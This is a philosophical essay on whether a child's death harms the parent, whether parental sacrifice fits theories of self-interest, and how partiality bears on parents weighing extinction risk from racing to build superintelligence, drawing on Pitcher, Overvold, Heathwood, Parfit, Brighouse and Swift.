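George Pitcher's article "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) uses the example of the philosopher and bishop George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14 (described in Hauskeller, *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, 2017). Pitcher supposes that a genetic condition had made William's early death inevitable. Knowing this would have made Berkeley miserable. But Pitcher argues that the bad thing for Berkeley was that his son was going to die young, which was true whether or not he knew it.

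Pitcher then imagines that Berkeley died first. Berkeley would never have learned of William's death, but while he was alive he would have had a son who was going to die young. The harm therefore falls on the living Berkeley, whom Pitcher calls the ante-mortem person, and not on Berkeley after his death. The same reasoning applies if father and son die together, since a man whose ten-year-old son dies with him in a failed launch has spent ten years as the father of a boy who would die at ten.

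This relies on Pitcher's rough definition of a misfortune as something contrary to one of a person's important desires or interests. Walter Ott, who rejects harm after death, illustrates the idea in *Are There Duties To The Dead* (Philosophy Now, 2012) with a Mrs White, who built her life around her chief interest, her business. If the business fails after she dies, an aim she had while alive fails with it. Many parents build their lives around a child at least as thoroughly.

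### Whether there is anyone left to harm

Epicurus's classic objection is that the events after our death have not happened while we exist, and once they happen, we no longer exist. Hauskeller argues that harming someone, like kicking or kissing them, requires them to be there. He thinks people can wrong the dead, for example by breaking a promise to them, but cannot harm them.

Hauskeller also thinks a wife's secret affair wrongs her husband but does not harm him if he never finds out. So he accepts something like the first premise for the living as well as the dead. His comparison with kicking will not persuade anyone who thinks Nagel's betrayed man is unfortunate, since nothing touches that man either.

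A separate objection to Pitcher's reply is that if the harm falls on the living person but depends on what happens later, later events seem to change the past. Heathwood answers with the example of Mia, a smoker who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes another in five years, it will turn out that today's was not her last, but the later cigarette will not have altered today's. Similarly, what happens to a boy determines whether his mother's hope for him was one that came true.

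Hauskeller replies that this requires facts about the future to be settled already, so that nothing could turn out differently. The difficulty is easy to miss in Berkeley's case, because the genetic condition settled William's fate while his father was alive. Whether a launch will fail, however, need not be settled in advance. But someone who believes that the future is open can say that the mother's hope counts as disappointed only once the launch has failed. Heathwood allows that this view may have serious problems, though backward causation is not one of them. For a mother deciding whether to accept the gamble, it is enough that her hope has some probability of being disappointed.

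Hauskeller's final worry is that if events after death could make a life better or worse, no life would ever be complete. A philosopher's masterpiece might be lost after his death, turn up 200 years later and then be forgotten for good, so that his life would get worse, better and worse again. This could not happen to a parent who dies in a universal extinction, because there would be no later events to change how well the parent's life went.

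Changing desires are a harder problem. Richard Brandt imagines that his six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster on the boy's own fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, missing it does not seem to harm him. A dead mother no longer has any desire about whether her child lives, so perhaps the child's death does not harm her either.

One reply is that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. The boy presumably wants to ride at fifty only if he still feels like it. A mother wants her son to live even after she is no longer around to want it, or she would not name a guardian in her will. This reply is good but incomplete. If the boy had insisted at six that he wanted the ride even if he later came to hate the idea, it would still seem harmless to ignore that wish when he is fifty.

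Perhaps aims matter more here than wishes. By the time of the launch, the mother has put ten years of work into raising her son, whereas the boy has put none into the roller coaster. She also still has this aim when she decides about the gamble, so it is not a desire she has outgrown. Her own death defeats part of the aim, because she wanted to raise him herself. If he survives, his aunt can finish raising him and much of his mother's work will last into his adult life, but all of that is lost if he dies too. So on Parfit's success theory, his death can add to her loss, though by less than the whole value of the years he would have had.

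### Slow catastrophes and known risks

The second premise fails if the catastrophe is slow enough for parents to see what is happening to their children. Then even a hedonist has to count the parents' fear and grief while they last. Suppose this suffering cancels out the value of ten good years for a parent. Without discounting, Bostrom's acceptable risk falls only from 97% to about 96%, because ten years is little compared with 1,400. With his 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to about 34%.

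A slow catastrophe would also let parents care for their children. A father who spends his last week keeping his daughter warm and telling her stories is being a good father, and on some objective-list theories that is good for him, even though the week is terrible. But if he dies first, he may spend his final hours worrying about who will look after her, which he wouldn't do if extinction were sudden.

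Foreknowledge affects parents even if the end is sudden. A mother who learns that her son has a one in five chance of dying in a launch next year can lie awake over it tonight, and hedonists will count every bad night. But her dread comes from living with the risk, and she suffers it whether or not the launch later succeeds. Making the launch safer or credibly ruling it out would relieve her, but so would holding it sooner or not telling her about the risk. To a hedonist, her dread is a reason for any of these, whatever the effect on her son.

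Some people already consider the risk before having children. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Mourning a life without AI* thought it a valid choice to have a child one expects to die at ten or twenty, and would rather "lose a war with one more person on my team". Someone replied that about half of all children ever born died before the age of 15, so a 50% chance of not reaching adulthood can't be a good enough reason to have none. However, the parents of those earlier children often outlived them and grieved for them.

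The theories differ most over sudden death. The table shows what a child's death adds to the parent's own loss in each case, and includes Overvold's theory, which counts only desires for things that require the parent to exist.

| View | Both die suddenly | Both die slowly | Parent survives alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Nothing | Fear and grief while they last | Years of grief and lost company |
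| Unrestricted desire theory | Failure of the wish that the child live and do well | The same, and of any wish that the child not suffer | The same, and of the wish for a life together |
| Success theory | Loss of what the upbringing had achieved | The same, and failure to protect the child | Failure of the whole unfinished upbringing |
| Overvold's desire theory | Nothing | Failure of the wish to keep the child safe while the parent lives | Failure of the wish to share the child's life |
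| Objective-list theory | Little, unless children's fortunes are on the list | The same, perhaps with some good in caring for the child | Loss of the relationship |

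## Parental sacrifice and the limits of self-interest

The more a theory counts a child's good as part of the parent's own, the less a parent can sacrifice for the child. Suppose a father knowingly gives his life to push his daughter out of the path of a lorry, and he wants her to live more than he wants anything else. If getting what he most wanted was best for him, then dying to save her was in his own interest. Yet nearly everyone would say that he sacrificed his life for hers.

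Many philosophers have concluded that a person's self-interest can't include everything they care about. If these philosophers are right, a mother who turns down a chance at 1,400 more years of life because of the danger to her son may be acting well, but may also be acting against her own interests.

### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, criticised the view that a person's self-interest is whatever the person most wants to do, all things considered. (Nicholas Decker's claim that whatever he chooses maximises his own well-being is a rough version of it.) Defenders of this view usually require the person to be fully informed, since someone who misreads the length of a layover may prefer the worse flight. The argument has five steps:

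1. A person's self-interest lies in what they would most want to do if they were fully informed.
2. For an act to be a self-sacrifice, the person must do it voluntarily, foresee a loss to themselves, and have an alternative that they correctly believe would be better for them.
3. A voluntary act is the one the person most wants to do.
4. So a voluntary and fully informed act is always in the person's self-interest.
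5. So no act can be a self-sacrifice.

The second step defines self-sacrifice leniently. Overvold admits that his definition includes trivial losses, whereas people normally reserve the word for large ones. In the third step, he uses "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, including a sense of duty, so someone who does an unpleasant duty is not a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on altruism points out that this broad use makes it a tautology that people always act on their desires. That doesn't hurt the argument, because the view it attacks relies on the same broad sense of "want". It does make that view look suspicious, since a tautology about wanting could hardly guarantee that every well-informed person does what is best for them.

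*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011) quotes Overvold's example of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself in a way that looks like an accident. All four sons finish college and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that the father would otherwise have failed to raise the fees, felt guilty from time to time, got over it and lived a long and satisfying life, while his sons would have done a little less well. The father knows all this and still prefers to die. If what a person prefers, knowing the outcomes, is best for him, then dying was best for the father, though he plainly gave up a good life for his sons.

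Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, identifies four assumptions behind the argument: every desire counts towards well-being, only desires move people to help others, people are always best off satisfying their strongest present desires, and desires move people in proportion to their strength. A desire theorist can allow for sacrifice by dropping any one of these.

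### Leaving some desires out

Overvold's own solution was to count only desires for things that require the person to exist, which excludes the father's desire that his sons go to college. To decide whether he sacrificed himself, we ask what he would have done without the excluded desires. He would presumably have stayed alive, so his death was a sacrifice. The sons' fortunes can still affect his welfare indirectly, because if their failure would make him miserable, his desire not to be miserable counts.

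Parfit's success theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, gives a less clear result. It excludes the father's wish that his sons go to college but counts his wish to be a father who provided for them, and Parfit allows events after a person's death to fulfil such a wish. So the father's death benefits him in one way, and it is a sacrifice only if the decades he gives up would have been worth more to him.

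Mariqueo-Russell raises a similar difficulty with an everyday example. Someone wants to help a friend learn to ride a bike, and buys the bike at considerable expense. This desire is partly about the helper and partly about the friend, so it seems wrong that fulfilling it should benefit the helper as much as fulfilling an equally strong desire purely about himself. Many of a parent's desires are mixed in this way. A mother who wants to help her son pass his exams wants to do something herself, but she would also be pleased if he passed without her help.

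Restricting which desires count also risks leaving out too much. Heathwood thinks it goes against the spirit of a desire theory to ignore a person's wish for their children's success. Mariqueo-Russell adds that many altruistic acts seem to make the altruist better off, which is hard to explain if altruistic desires never count.

Heathwood's later paper *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (2019) offers a different restriction, distinguishing merely being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only attraction counts, a man who dies out of grim duty may gain nothing by it. But Mariqueo-Russell observes that a parent who can prevent terrible harm to their children may feel real enthusiasm for the sacrifice. It would be strange if that enthusiasm made the parent's death less of a sacrifice.

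### Counting over a whole life

In his 2011 paper, Heathwood counts every desire, including the father's wish for his sons, but changes how to add them up. He calls the kind of theory that Overvold attacked "life preferentism", on which the best life for someone is the one they now prefer. He favours "desire satisfactionism", on which the best life is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, counting all the desires the person would have during that life. It gives the father's present preferences no special weight over those he would have in thirty years.

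The father satisfies one very strong desire by dying. If he lived, that desire would go unsatisfied, but he would have decades in which he got most of what he wanted. The longer life can easily have the better balance of satisfied to unsatisfied desires. If it does, he knowingly prefers the life that is worse for him.

Heathwood thinks that someone could vividly understand two lives and still prefer the one that would satisfy fewer of their desires. People skip the dentist, for example, even though they know they'll regret it. Some might blame weakness of will, so he also gives a stranger case, in which an evil genius offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In the first, she will live decadently and enjoy it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she will toil and hate it, while everyone else flourishes, but she will get no satisfaction from that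 because she will no longer want them to. She knows that the decadent life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she is benevolent now and can't bring herself to choose it.

This seems to be a desire theorist's best reply. It lets us say that the sons' education was good for their father, but that he gave up far more for it than it was worth to him. Overvold's argument shows that a parent's informed choice doesn't settle what is best for the parent, but it leaves open the possibility that a child's good is part of the parent's own.

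Smaller sacrifices are harder for Heathwood to explain, because they don't take decades from anyone's life. He imagines Alice, who badly wants to go dancing but spends Friday night at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. Since she stays all evening, being there may seem to satisfy her strongest desire. Heathwood replies that we must compare this with the desires she would have satisfied at the disco, such as hearing the song that was playing and dancing with the person in front of her. If she would have spent the night there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not obvious that she gave anything up. Similarly, a father who misses a concert to sit with his feverish son may not have lost much if he would have spent the concert checking his phone.

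Mariqueo-Russell thinks this leaves out how some sacrifices feel at the time. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may feel that they are frustrating stronger desires than they satisfy. They may be right, because a weaker desire can sometimes move a person more than a stronger one. Mariqueo-Russell supports this with the example of a severely depressed man who wanted to attend his son's wedding so much that he had electroshock therapy beforehand, although he had always hated the idea of it. On the day, he could not get out of bed. He seems to have still wanted to go but lacked the motivation.

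That may well explain the leaflets, but it doesn't fit the gravest parental sacrifices. A father who steps in front of a lorry to save his child doesn't seem to be acting on one of his weaker desires.

It is also hard to say that he acts on a moral belief instead of a desire. Mariqueo-Russell points out that people sometimes save a loved one whom they know will go on to do great harm, against their own moral judgement. Love seems to explain these cases better than moral belief does. Heathwood's more general reason for not relying on this reply is that it would make a theory of well-being depend on an unsettled dispute about motivation.

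### What someone who loved him would want

Heathwood lists Stephen Darwall among the philosophers who accept Overvold's objection. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Darwall ties a person's good to what someone who cared for that person would have reason to want for them, for their own sake. On this view, whether the insurance scheme was good for the father depends on what his brother would want for him, if his brother loved him. The brother would surely beg him not to do it, so the view easily explains why the death was a sacrifice.

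But the brother needs some idea of what would make the father's life go well. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, takes from John Rawls the point that benevolence depends on the other person having interests of their own. If you ask a friend what he hopes for and he says only that he wants his life to go as well as possible, you still don't know how to help him. The father could give a much more helpful answer by saying that he wants his sons to go to college. His brother might then want the boys to get there for the father's sake, just as he might want the father to finish building a boat. So Darwall's approach can give the right result about the sacrifice without settling how much of the sons' good is also their father's.

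### Whose desire it is and what it aims at

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, dealt with a simpler form of the problem in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). Some people argued that everyone always acts from self-love, because people's desires and the pleasure of satisfying them are their own. Butler replied that if we talk this way, nobody could act from anything else, but that "this is not the language of mankind".

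Moran explains the mistake as a confusion between the subject of a desire, the person who has it, and its object, the thing desired. If I help a stranger across the road, the desire to help is mine, but its object is that the stranger gets across safely. The confusion is easy to make because "satisfaction" has two senses. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, while a person is satisfied when they feel pleased. A man can want fame, become famous and find it empty. Overvold's father was dead by the time he got what he wanted, so he felt nothing.

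Butler went further and argued that self-love could not be anyone's only motive. He thought happiness consists in getting things we already want for other reasons, so a person without such wants would have nothing to pursue except avoiding pain. David Hume noted that people sacrifice their own ease and safety for revenge. Moran remarks that if people can want to harm someone for its own sake, it would be arbitrary to deny that they can want to help someone for its own sake.

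The economist Amartya Sen nevertheless counted acting from sympathy as egoistic, arguing that the sympathetic person is satisfying their own preferences. Schmidtz disagrees in *Reasons for Altruism*, arguing that a preference is egoistic because of its content, not because someone has it. Schmidtz and Butler seem right on this point. A father who takes the night shift so that his daughter can have piano lessons wants her to have the lessons, and it would be perverse to call him selfish just because the wish is his.

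Butler's distinction shows that the father's motive is unselfish, which answers people who think that all motives are selfish. But an unrestricted desire theorist can agree and still hold that the piano lessons are good for the father, because a person can benefit from something without having sought it for the benefit. Overvold's argument concerns the separate question of what counts as a loss.

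T. M. Scanlon uses a related distinction to argue that well-being plays little part in how people decide what to do. As Moran explains, "the good for" someone can mean whatever that person has reason to value, or only what benefits them. A daughter's recovery is part of the father's good in the first sense, whichever theory of well-being is correct. Scanlon says that the idea of well-being is "transparent" from the person's own point of view. When the father tries to think about his own well-being, he finds himself thinking about his daughter, his work and his friends, and he values most of these for reasons other than their benefit to him.

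That is probably true of most parents most of the time, as it was of Wolf when she sewed the butterfly costume. But a claim that a self-interested person should accept a given risk is about what benefits that person, not about everything they value.

### Between egoism and impartiality

A parent's concern is often unselfish but rarely impartial. In *Self and others* (1971), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad uses the term "self-referential altruism" for the ordinary morality that lies between selfishness and impartiality. People who hold it believe they have special obligations to others because of particular relationships, such as belonging to the same family or country. A mother's partial concern for her son is altruistic because it is for his sake, and self-referential because it depends on his being hers.

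Broad contrasts self-referential altruism with ethical neutralism, according to which everyone's good matters equally and our duty is to bring about the greatest total good. He suggests how a neutralist could explain why so few people accept neutralism. A society whose members would make sacrifices for it, and for smaller groups within it, would tend to outlast a society of egoists and to defeat one whose members were as ready to die for outsiders as for their own. Its moral attitudes would then spread by conquest and prestige, whether or not they were correct. Broad concludes only that the popularity of self-referential altruism doesn't refute neutralism. Whether parents are right to favour their children is a separate question from whether doing so counts as self-interest.

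Neera Badhwar doubts that we should always have to choose between the labels "altruistic" and "self-interested". In *Altruism Versus Self-Interest: Sometimes a False Dichotomy*, she criticizes moral philosophers from Kant and Mill to Rawls and Thomas Nagel for typically equating moral concern with altruism and treating the pursuit of one's own interests as having no moral worth, however honest, farsighted or courageous it may be.

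Altruism and self-interest can coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on altruism calls an act weakly altruistic if it is motivated at least partly by a wish to benefit someone else, and strongly altruistic if the person also believes they will lose by it. A father who teaches his daughter to swim, and enjoys every minute, is altruistic only in the weak sense. Aristotle goes further. He thinks that acting justly and generously is part of living well, so treating others well never leaves the person who does it worse off. But then the father in front of the lorry would have lost nothing, which raises Overvold's problem again.

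Schmidtz better explains how self-interest and sacrifice can be connected. He argues that people who care only about themselves have too little to live for, so even a self-regarding person has reason to start caring about others. This works only if they come to care about others for those people's sake, and such concern may later conflict with their own health or survival. On this account, it can be prudent to become the sort of parent who would die for a child, even though dying would still be a loss for the parent.

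### Thirty years and a 5% risk

Suppose a doctor offers a mother a treatment that will add 30 years to her life but has a 5% chance of killing her ten-year-old daughter. Without it, the mother can expect to live 40 more years and her daughter 70. If the treatment kills the daughter, it does so at once, and the mother still gets her extra years. The mother understands all this and refuses.

Since 5% is one in twenty, refusing is prudent only if her daughter's death would be more than twenty times as bad for her as going without the 30 years. That is equivalent to losing more than 600 ordinary years of her own life. For a hedonist, the whole loss would have to consist of grief and lost company. Spread over the 70 years she would live after the treatment, it would make each year more than seven times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Discounting distant years at 3% reduces this to about three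 times as bad, which is still a lot to assume about 70 years.

Refusing still isn't prudent if the daughter's whole good is part of the mother's own, as long as a year of the daughter's life counts the same as a year of the mother's. A 5% chance that the daughter loses 70 years is an expected loss of 3.5 years, against a certain gain of 30 for the mother. For refusing to be prudent, the daughter's years would have to count more than eight and a half times as much as her mother's.

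A success theorist has a better case. Parfit's preferred version considers preferences about a life as a whole, and the strength of these need not be proportional to the number of years. The mother might think that killing her daughter for the sake of a longer old age would ruin her life, and that living 70 years instead of 40 would be a fairly modest improvement. Her desire not to kill her daughter is also about what she herself does, so Overvold could count it as part of her self-interest.

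| View | How it describes the refusal | Whether refusing is prudent |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Giving up good years to avoid a small chance of grief | Only if the grief would be extraordinarily bad |
| Life preferentism | Choosing the option she prefers, so no sacrifice | Yes, because she is fully informed |
| Overvold's restriction | A sacrifice, if she would accept without her wish that her daughter live | Only if her remaining desires favour refusing |
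| Success theory | Protecting what she has done as a mother | Only if killing her daughter would ruin her life as a whole |
| Desire satisfactionism | Preferring a prospect that is probably worse for her | Probably not |
| Darwall's approach | Possibly turning down what a loving sister would want for her | Only if the sister would want her to refuse for her own sake |
| Self-referential altruism | Protecting her daughter because she is her daughter | Not necessarily |
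| Aristotle's view | Acting well, which is part of living well | Yes, if refusing is the virtuous choice |
| Scanlon's view | Thinking about her daughter and not her own well-being | She need not consider this |

Badhwar's point is that a refusal can be altruistic even in the rows where it is also prudent.

A neutralist who counted only years of life would tell the mother to accept, because the expected gain far exceeds the expected loss. An egoist would usually tell her the same. Her refusal fits Broad's description unusually well because she gives her daughter's life far more weight than either of them would.

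The mother may have another reason for refusing, which these sums leave out. Schmidtz distinguishes concern for people, which is caring about how life treats them, from respect, which is caring about how we treat them and limiting what we do accordingly. Suppose that the daughter already has a disease with a 5% chance of killing her, and that her mother can cure it only by giving up the treatment. The numbers are the same as before. A mother who would give up the 30 years in both cases may be acting purely from concern. If she would refuse to put her daughter at risk but would not give up 30 years to cure her, respect probably explains much of her refusal, because she won't risk her daughter's life for her own gain even when the odds are good.

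That attitude applies less straightforwardly to superintelligence, because most parents would not be the people launching it and their children would also stand to gain extra years of life.

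## Favouring one's own children when everyone bears the risk

The mother who turns down the treatment protects her own daughter, and nobody else's child is worse off because of it. A parent who builds superintelligence cannot keep the matter within the family. Suppose a father runs an AI company, and his daughter has a disease that will probably kill her in her twenties. By skipping some safety tests, he could launch two years sooner, in time for a cure. Her mortality hazard is so high that the added risk of extinction is worth taking for her. Suppose also that it isn't worth taking for people in general, even after counting everyone else whom an earlier launch might save. (If it were, he would have no need to mention his daughter.)

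The father wants the early launch for his daughter's sake, so his concern is what Broad called self-referential altruism. Such concern is unselfish but not necessarily right.

Moral philosophers usually discuss such cases under the heading of partiality. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, separates permissions from duties. A permission allows someone to do less good than they could because the result is better for them or for a person close to them, as when they give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger. A duty requires them to put the person close to them first, and they wrong that person if they don't. Most people believe in both, though the philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued against the permissions.

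The father would be putting strangers in danger, so he would need more than a permission to give strangers less or a duty to help his own child first. According to Lange, duties to people close to us can also sometimes override a duty not to harm someone else, where a similar duty to a stranger could not. For example, a mother might be allowed to injure someone slightly to get her son something he badly needs. How much harm such duties can justify depends on why partiality is justified.

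### Commitments, relationships and persons

Bernard Williams based partiality on what he called ground projects, the long-running commitments that give a life meaning and partly make people who they are. Bringing up a daughter can be one of these, but that alone does not explain why a father who gives up on her wrongs her, since a drummer who gives up the drums wrongs nobody. Some defenders of Williams's view reply that parent and child share a joint project, which can create duties. Others use the view to explain only why parents are permitted to favour their children, and trace parents' duties to something else, such as having made the child dependent on them.

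On this account, the father may favour his daughter because of her place in his life. But other parents' children have the same place in theirs, and he would be gambling with all of them. If he has spent twenty years trying to build superintelligence, that is a ground project too, and his commitments might allow him to do the same things to other people to finish his work as they do for his daughter's sake. This is a good reason to think that such commitments don't allow him to do very much to other people.

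Samuel Scheffler thinks that relationships, as well as projects, can justify partiality. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, he argues that part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is seeing it as a source of reasons. Someone who says he treasures a friendship, but never sees his friend's troubles as a reason to help, does not really treasure it. Niko Kolodny also thinks relationships justify partiality, and appeals to the history two people share. This easily explains why the daughter has a claim on her father that she has on no other adult.

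Critics object that a loving parent thinks about the child, not the relationship. Williams made a similar complaint about moral theory. He imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and said that if the man stops to consider whether morality permits him to save his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate Parental Partiality* (2009), report Parfit's remark that Williams's own version still contains a thought too many. Williams supposed that the wife would hope her husband saved her because she was his wife, but she might have hoped he did it because she was Mary, or Jane. Kolodny answers that someone can value a relationship while keeping their attention on the other person.

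Scheffler himself raised a different worry, known as the distributive objection. Lange illustrates it with a society of three people, A, B and C, who begin with the same duties to one another. A and B then become close, gaining both a rewarding relationship and a claim to each other's help, while C now comes last whenever A or B can help only one person. The usual reply is that A and B owe each other more than before without owing C any less.

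This reply does not help the father. If he owes other people's children no less than he did before his daughter was born, his duty not to endanger them is just as strong. If he owes them less, the objection is sound, and they have good reason to complain about an arrangement in which their lives count for less whenever somebody else has a baby.

Keller's book *Partiality* (2013) defends a third account, on which the reason to favour a loved one comes from that person's own value. In a short piece that Marshal Zeringue published as *Simon Keller's "Partiality"* (2013), Keller asks readers to imagine that their parents, Bill and Mary, have been in a house fire. He says the readers should rush to comfort them because they are Bill and Mary. He takes the idea from Iris Murdoch, who thought that love requires "really looking" at another person without attending to oneself or one's own needs. On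 Keller's account, the relationship explains why the loved one's value gives a reason to one person and not to another, but it is not itself the reason.

Strangers are valuable too, and if the couple next door are worth as much as Bill and Mary, it is hard to see why Bill and Mary should come first. According to Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?*, Keller answers partly that a relationship lets us see someone's value more fully, and partly that our partiality is itself a special good for them. Bill and Mary need comfort from their own child, which a kind neighbour can't quite replace.

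Of the three accounts, Keller's seems to give the least support to the early launch. When the father really looks at his daughter, what he sees is also true of the girl who sits next to her at school, and he would see it if he looked at that girl too. His company at his daughter's bedside is a special good that only he and a few others can give her, but being alive at forty is good for her whoever brings it about, and it is just as good for her classmate.

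### Love as a means to good results

An impartial moralist can approve of nearly everything parents ordinarily do. Peter Railton holds that our basic reasons are to promote everyone's good equally, but that caring for the people close to us is often the best way to do so. Parents know what their own baby's cry means, and they are there at night to hear it. If every adult tried to divide their attention equally among all the world's babies, the babies would do very badly. Looking after one's own child is therefore often the best thing to do, but as Lange points out, this argument doesn't give parents permission to do less than the best.

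In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's, and they cannot communicate. If both love their children, each will probably save one of their own, so two children will survive when six could have. Parfit still thinks it is better on the whole for parents to love their children this much.

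A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can therefore say that a parent acted wrongly from a motive that it would be wrong to lose, and that nobody should blame the parent. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, finds this unconvincing. He asks what it means to call the act wrong if neither blame nor remorse is appropriate. It may mean only that another act would have had better results, which a critic of consequentialism could readily accept.

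It is also odd to tell a father that he should comfort his daughter because parental comfort is an efficient system. Keller thinks it would be depressing to discover that parents who act out of love are systematically mistaken about their reasons. Impartialists answer that a parent's motive can differ from the justification for having it. Lange thinks this debate is at an impasse.

The impasse matters less for the early launch, because parental love is so useful for its close knowledge of one child and willingness to get up for her, and neither helps anyone judge whether a launch is safe enough. The impartial sum also weighs heavily against launching early. There are roughly two billion children under 15. Suppose that, after allowing for those it would cure, the average child loses one thousandth of the value of a life from the early launch. The total loss is equivalent to losing two million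 children. Even if the father's daughter gained an entire life, he would have to count her for more than two million others to favour the early launch.

Few defenders of partiality go nearly that far. The philosopher Stephen Asma comes closer than most, though he was talking about a roomful of people rather than two million. In *Against Fairness* (2012), he recalls blurting out during a panel discussion that he would strangle everyone in the room if it somehow prolonged his son's life. He was laughing when he said it, and the priest beside him was horrified.

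### Bedtime stories and expensive schools

Brighouse and Swift think that being a parent is a distinctive good, and they work out which kinds of favouritism that good requires. This gives a more exact account of what parents may do for their own children when it disadvantages other people.

Brighouse and Swift's central example is the bedtime story. A father who reads to his son shares a space and a story with him, calms him and gives the boy his full attention. The boy may also do better at school and in the job market than an equally talented child whose parents never read to him. Research on family background suggests that parenting styles may contribute at least as much to unequal prospects as gifts of money do. Brighouse and Swift would still protect bedtime stories, because without such activities parents and children would lose the core of what makes their relationship valuable.

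An expensive private school, chosen to give a child an edge over others, is different because parents and children can normally have a close and loving relationship without it. Brighouse and Swift concede that loving parents want their children's lives to go well in every way, and that something of value is lost if they may not act on this. But they think this value is smaller than that of a close relationship and depends on it, and is not enough to justify depriving other children of a fair chance in education and work.

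Brighouse and Swift allow parents to favour their own child more when the child faces serious harm. Parents who had to let their child go hungry, or run a high risk of assault, would be unable to protect someone who began life entirely dependent on them, and so would lose one of the most important parts of being a parent. A parent may therefore make sure that their own child, rather than someone else's, escapes such harm. Brighouse and Swift add that duties to one's own children do not automatically outweigh duties to others.

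They were writing about inequality, not extinction, but much of their argument applies here too. If the early launch offered the daughter money or a head start in life, it would resemble the expensive school. If that kind of benefit cannot justify reducing other children's chances of a good job, it can hardly justify reducing their chances of surviving to adulthood.

A cure for a fatal disease is a more serious matter, and here the father is protecting his daughter. But the parents whom Brighouse and Swift defend are choosing whom to protect. When food is short, a mother may feed her own son before the neighbours' children, which is very different from taking the neighbours' food. The father would expose other families to a new danger. Brighouse and Swift also ask whether parents could get the same good in a way that burdens others less. The father could spend his fortune on research into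 his daughter's disease and his evenings with her.

Parents who want a slower launch also impose costs on other people's children. Suppose a mother campaigns for ten more years of safety work because her son is healthy and can afford to wait. The daughter with the fatal disease can't, and neither can a great many others. But the mother's position is easier to defend. She would be delaying a possible rescue, whereas the father would be adding to a danger, and most people think it takes more to justify the second. (A strict consequentialist would see no difference in principle and would want to know the numbers.)

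### When every parent does the same

This report has so far considered only one parent favouring his child. Parfit asked what happens when every parent does this, first in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and at greater length in *Reasons and Persons*.

In the simplest of his cases, you and I cannot communicate. Each of us can either save our own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each child is better off if its own parent saves it. But if we both save our own child, both children suffer the greater harm, whereas they would suffer only the lesser one if we each saved the other's child.

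This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off, but here neither parent is selfish. As Parfit describes their aim, parents who want their child to be safe shouldn't mind who saves her, and by that standard each parent has failed.

Cases with only two parents are probably rare, but Parfit thinks larger ones are common. He describes poor fishermen trying to feed their families from a declining stock. Each man's children eat slightly better if he doesn't limit his catch, however much the others take. But all the children eat much worse if nobody limits his catch than if everyone does.

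A race to build superintelligence could have the same structure. In an invented example, two developers each have one child, and each developer can either race or hold back by proceeding at a safer pace. Racing benefits a developer's own child by 8% of the value of a child's life, through the family's wealth and earlier access to new medicine. The extinction risk it adds harms each of the two children by 5% of that value.

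| Illustration | The other developer holds back | The other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | Your child 0, theirs 0 | Your child −5, theirs +3 |
| **You race** | Your child +3, theirs −5 | Your child −2, theirs −2 |

If the other developer holds back, racing gives your child +3 instead of 0. If the other developer races, racing gives your child −2 instead of −5. Either way, racing is better for your child by 3. The other developer can reason the same way, and if both race, both children get −2 instead of the 0 they would have had if both had held back.

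This happens whenever the gain to one's own child is more than the harm one racer does to each child but less than the harm all the racers do together. In the example, the gain is 8 and those harms are 5 and 10. With more developers, it happens over a wider range of gains and the outcome is worse. If five developers all raced, each of their children would be at 8 − 25 = −17, but racing would still leave each developer's own child better off by 3 than not racing.

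This can happen even when the extinction risk is small and the parents are careful, as long as each family keeps its own gain and shares the danger with everyone. If a tax or a treaty cut the private gain from 8 to 4, racing would be worse for the racer's own child, and love for that child alone would be enough reason to slow down.

### Holding back if enough others do

Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. This is no objection to a theory of self-interest, which is only about how each person can do best for himself, not how things will go if everyone follows it. Parfit thinks morality is different because it is meant to answer how we should all act. So if common-sense morality requires each parent to put their own child first, and every child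 suffers as a result, he concludes that we should revise it.

Parfit's revision has an ideal part and a practical part. Ideally, if all of us giving priority to our own children would be worse for all of them, none of us should do it. In practice, some people will do it anyway, so Parfit defines *k* as the smallest number of people who could cooperate, by not giving this priority, and leave their own children better off than if nobody had cooperated. A parent ought to cooperate if they believe that at least *k* people, counting themselves, will do so.

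In the race between five developers, *k* is two. If one holds back alone, four are still racing and that developer's child is at −20, which is worse than the −17 of an all-out race. If two hold back, their children are at −15, which is better than −17, and the children of the three still racing are at −7. Parfit describes children like these three as free-riders, since they do well only because other parents did what was worse for their own children.

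This is uncomfortable to ask of a parent, because either of the two could improve their own child's outcome from −15 to −12 by rejoining the race. Parfit accepts that love for one's child is not a sufficient reason to cooperate here. He thinks that the cooperators together do better for all their children, and that each therefore ought to cooperate even though that act, taken alone, is worse for their own child.

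Communication makes this much easier. Two developers who can talk to each other could each promise to hold back if the other promises too. This promise is the best thing either can do for their own child, because it raises the child's outcome from −2 to 0. Under ordinary morality, parents should already make and keep such promises. Parfit takes this as a sign that common-sense morality comes close to recommending his revision.

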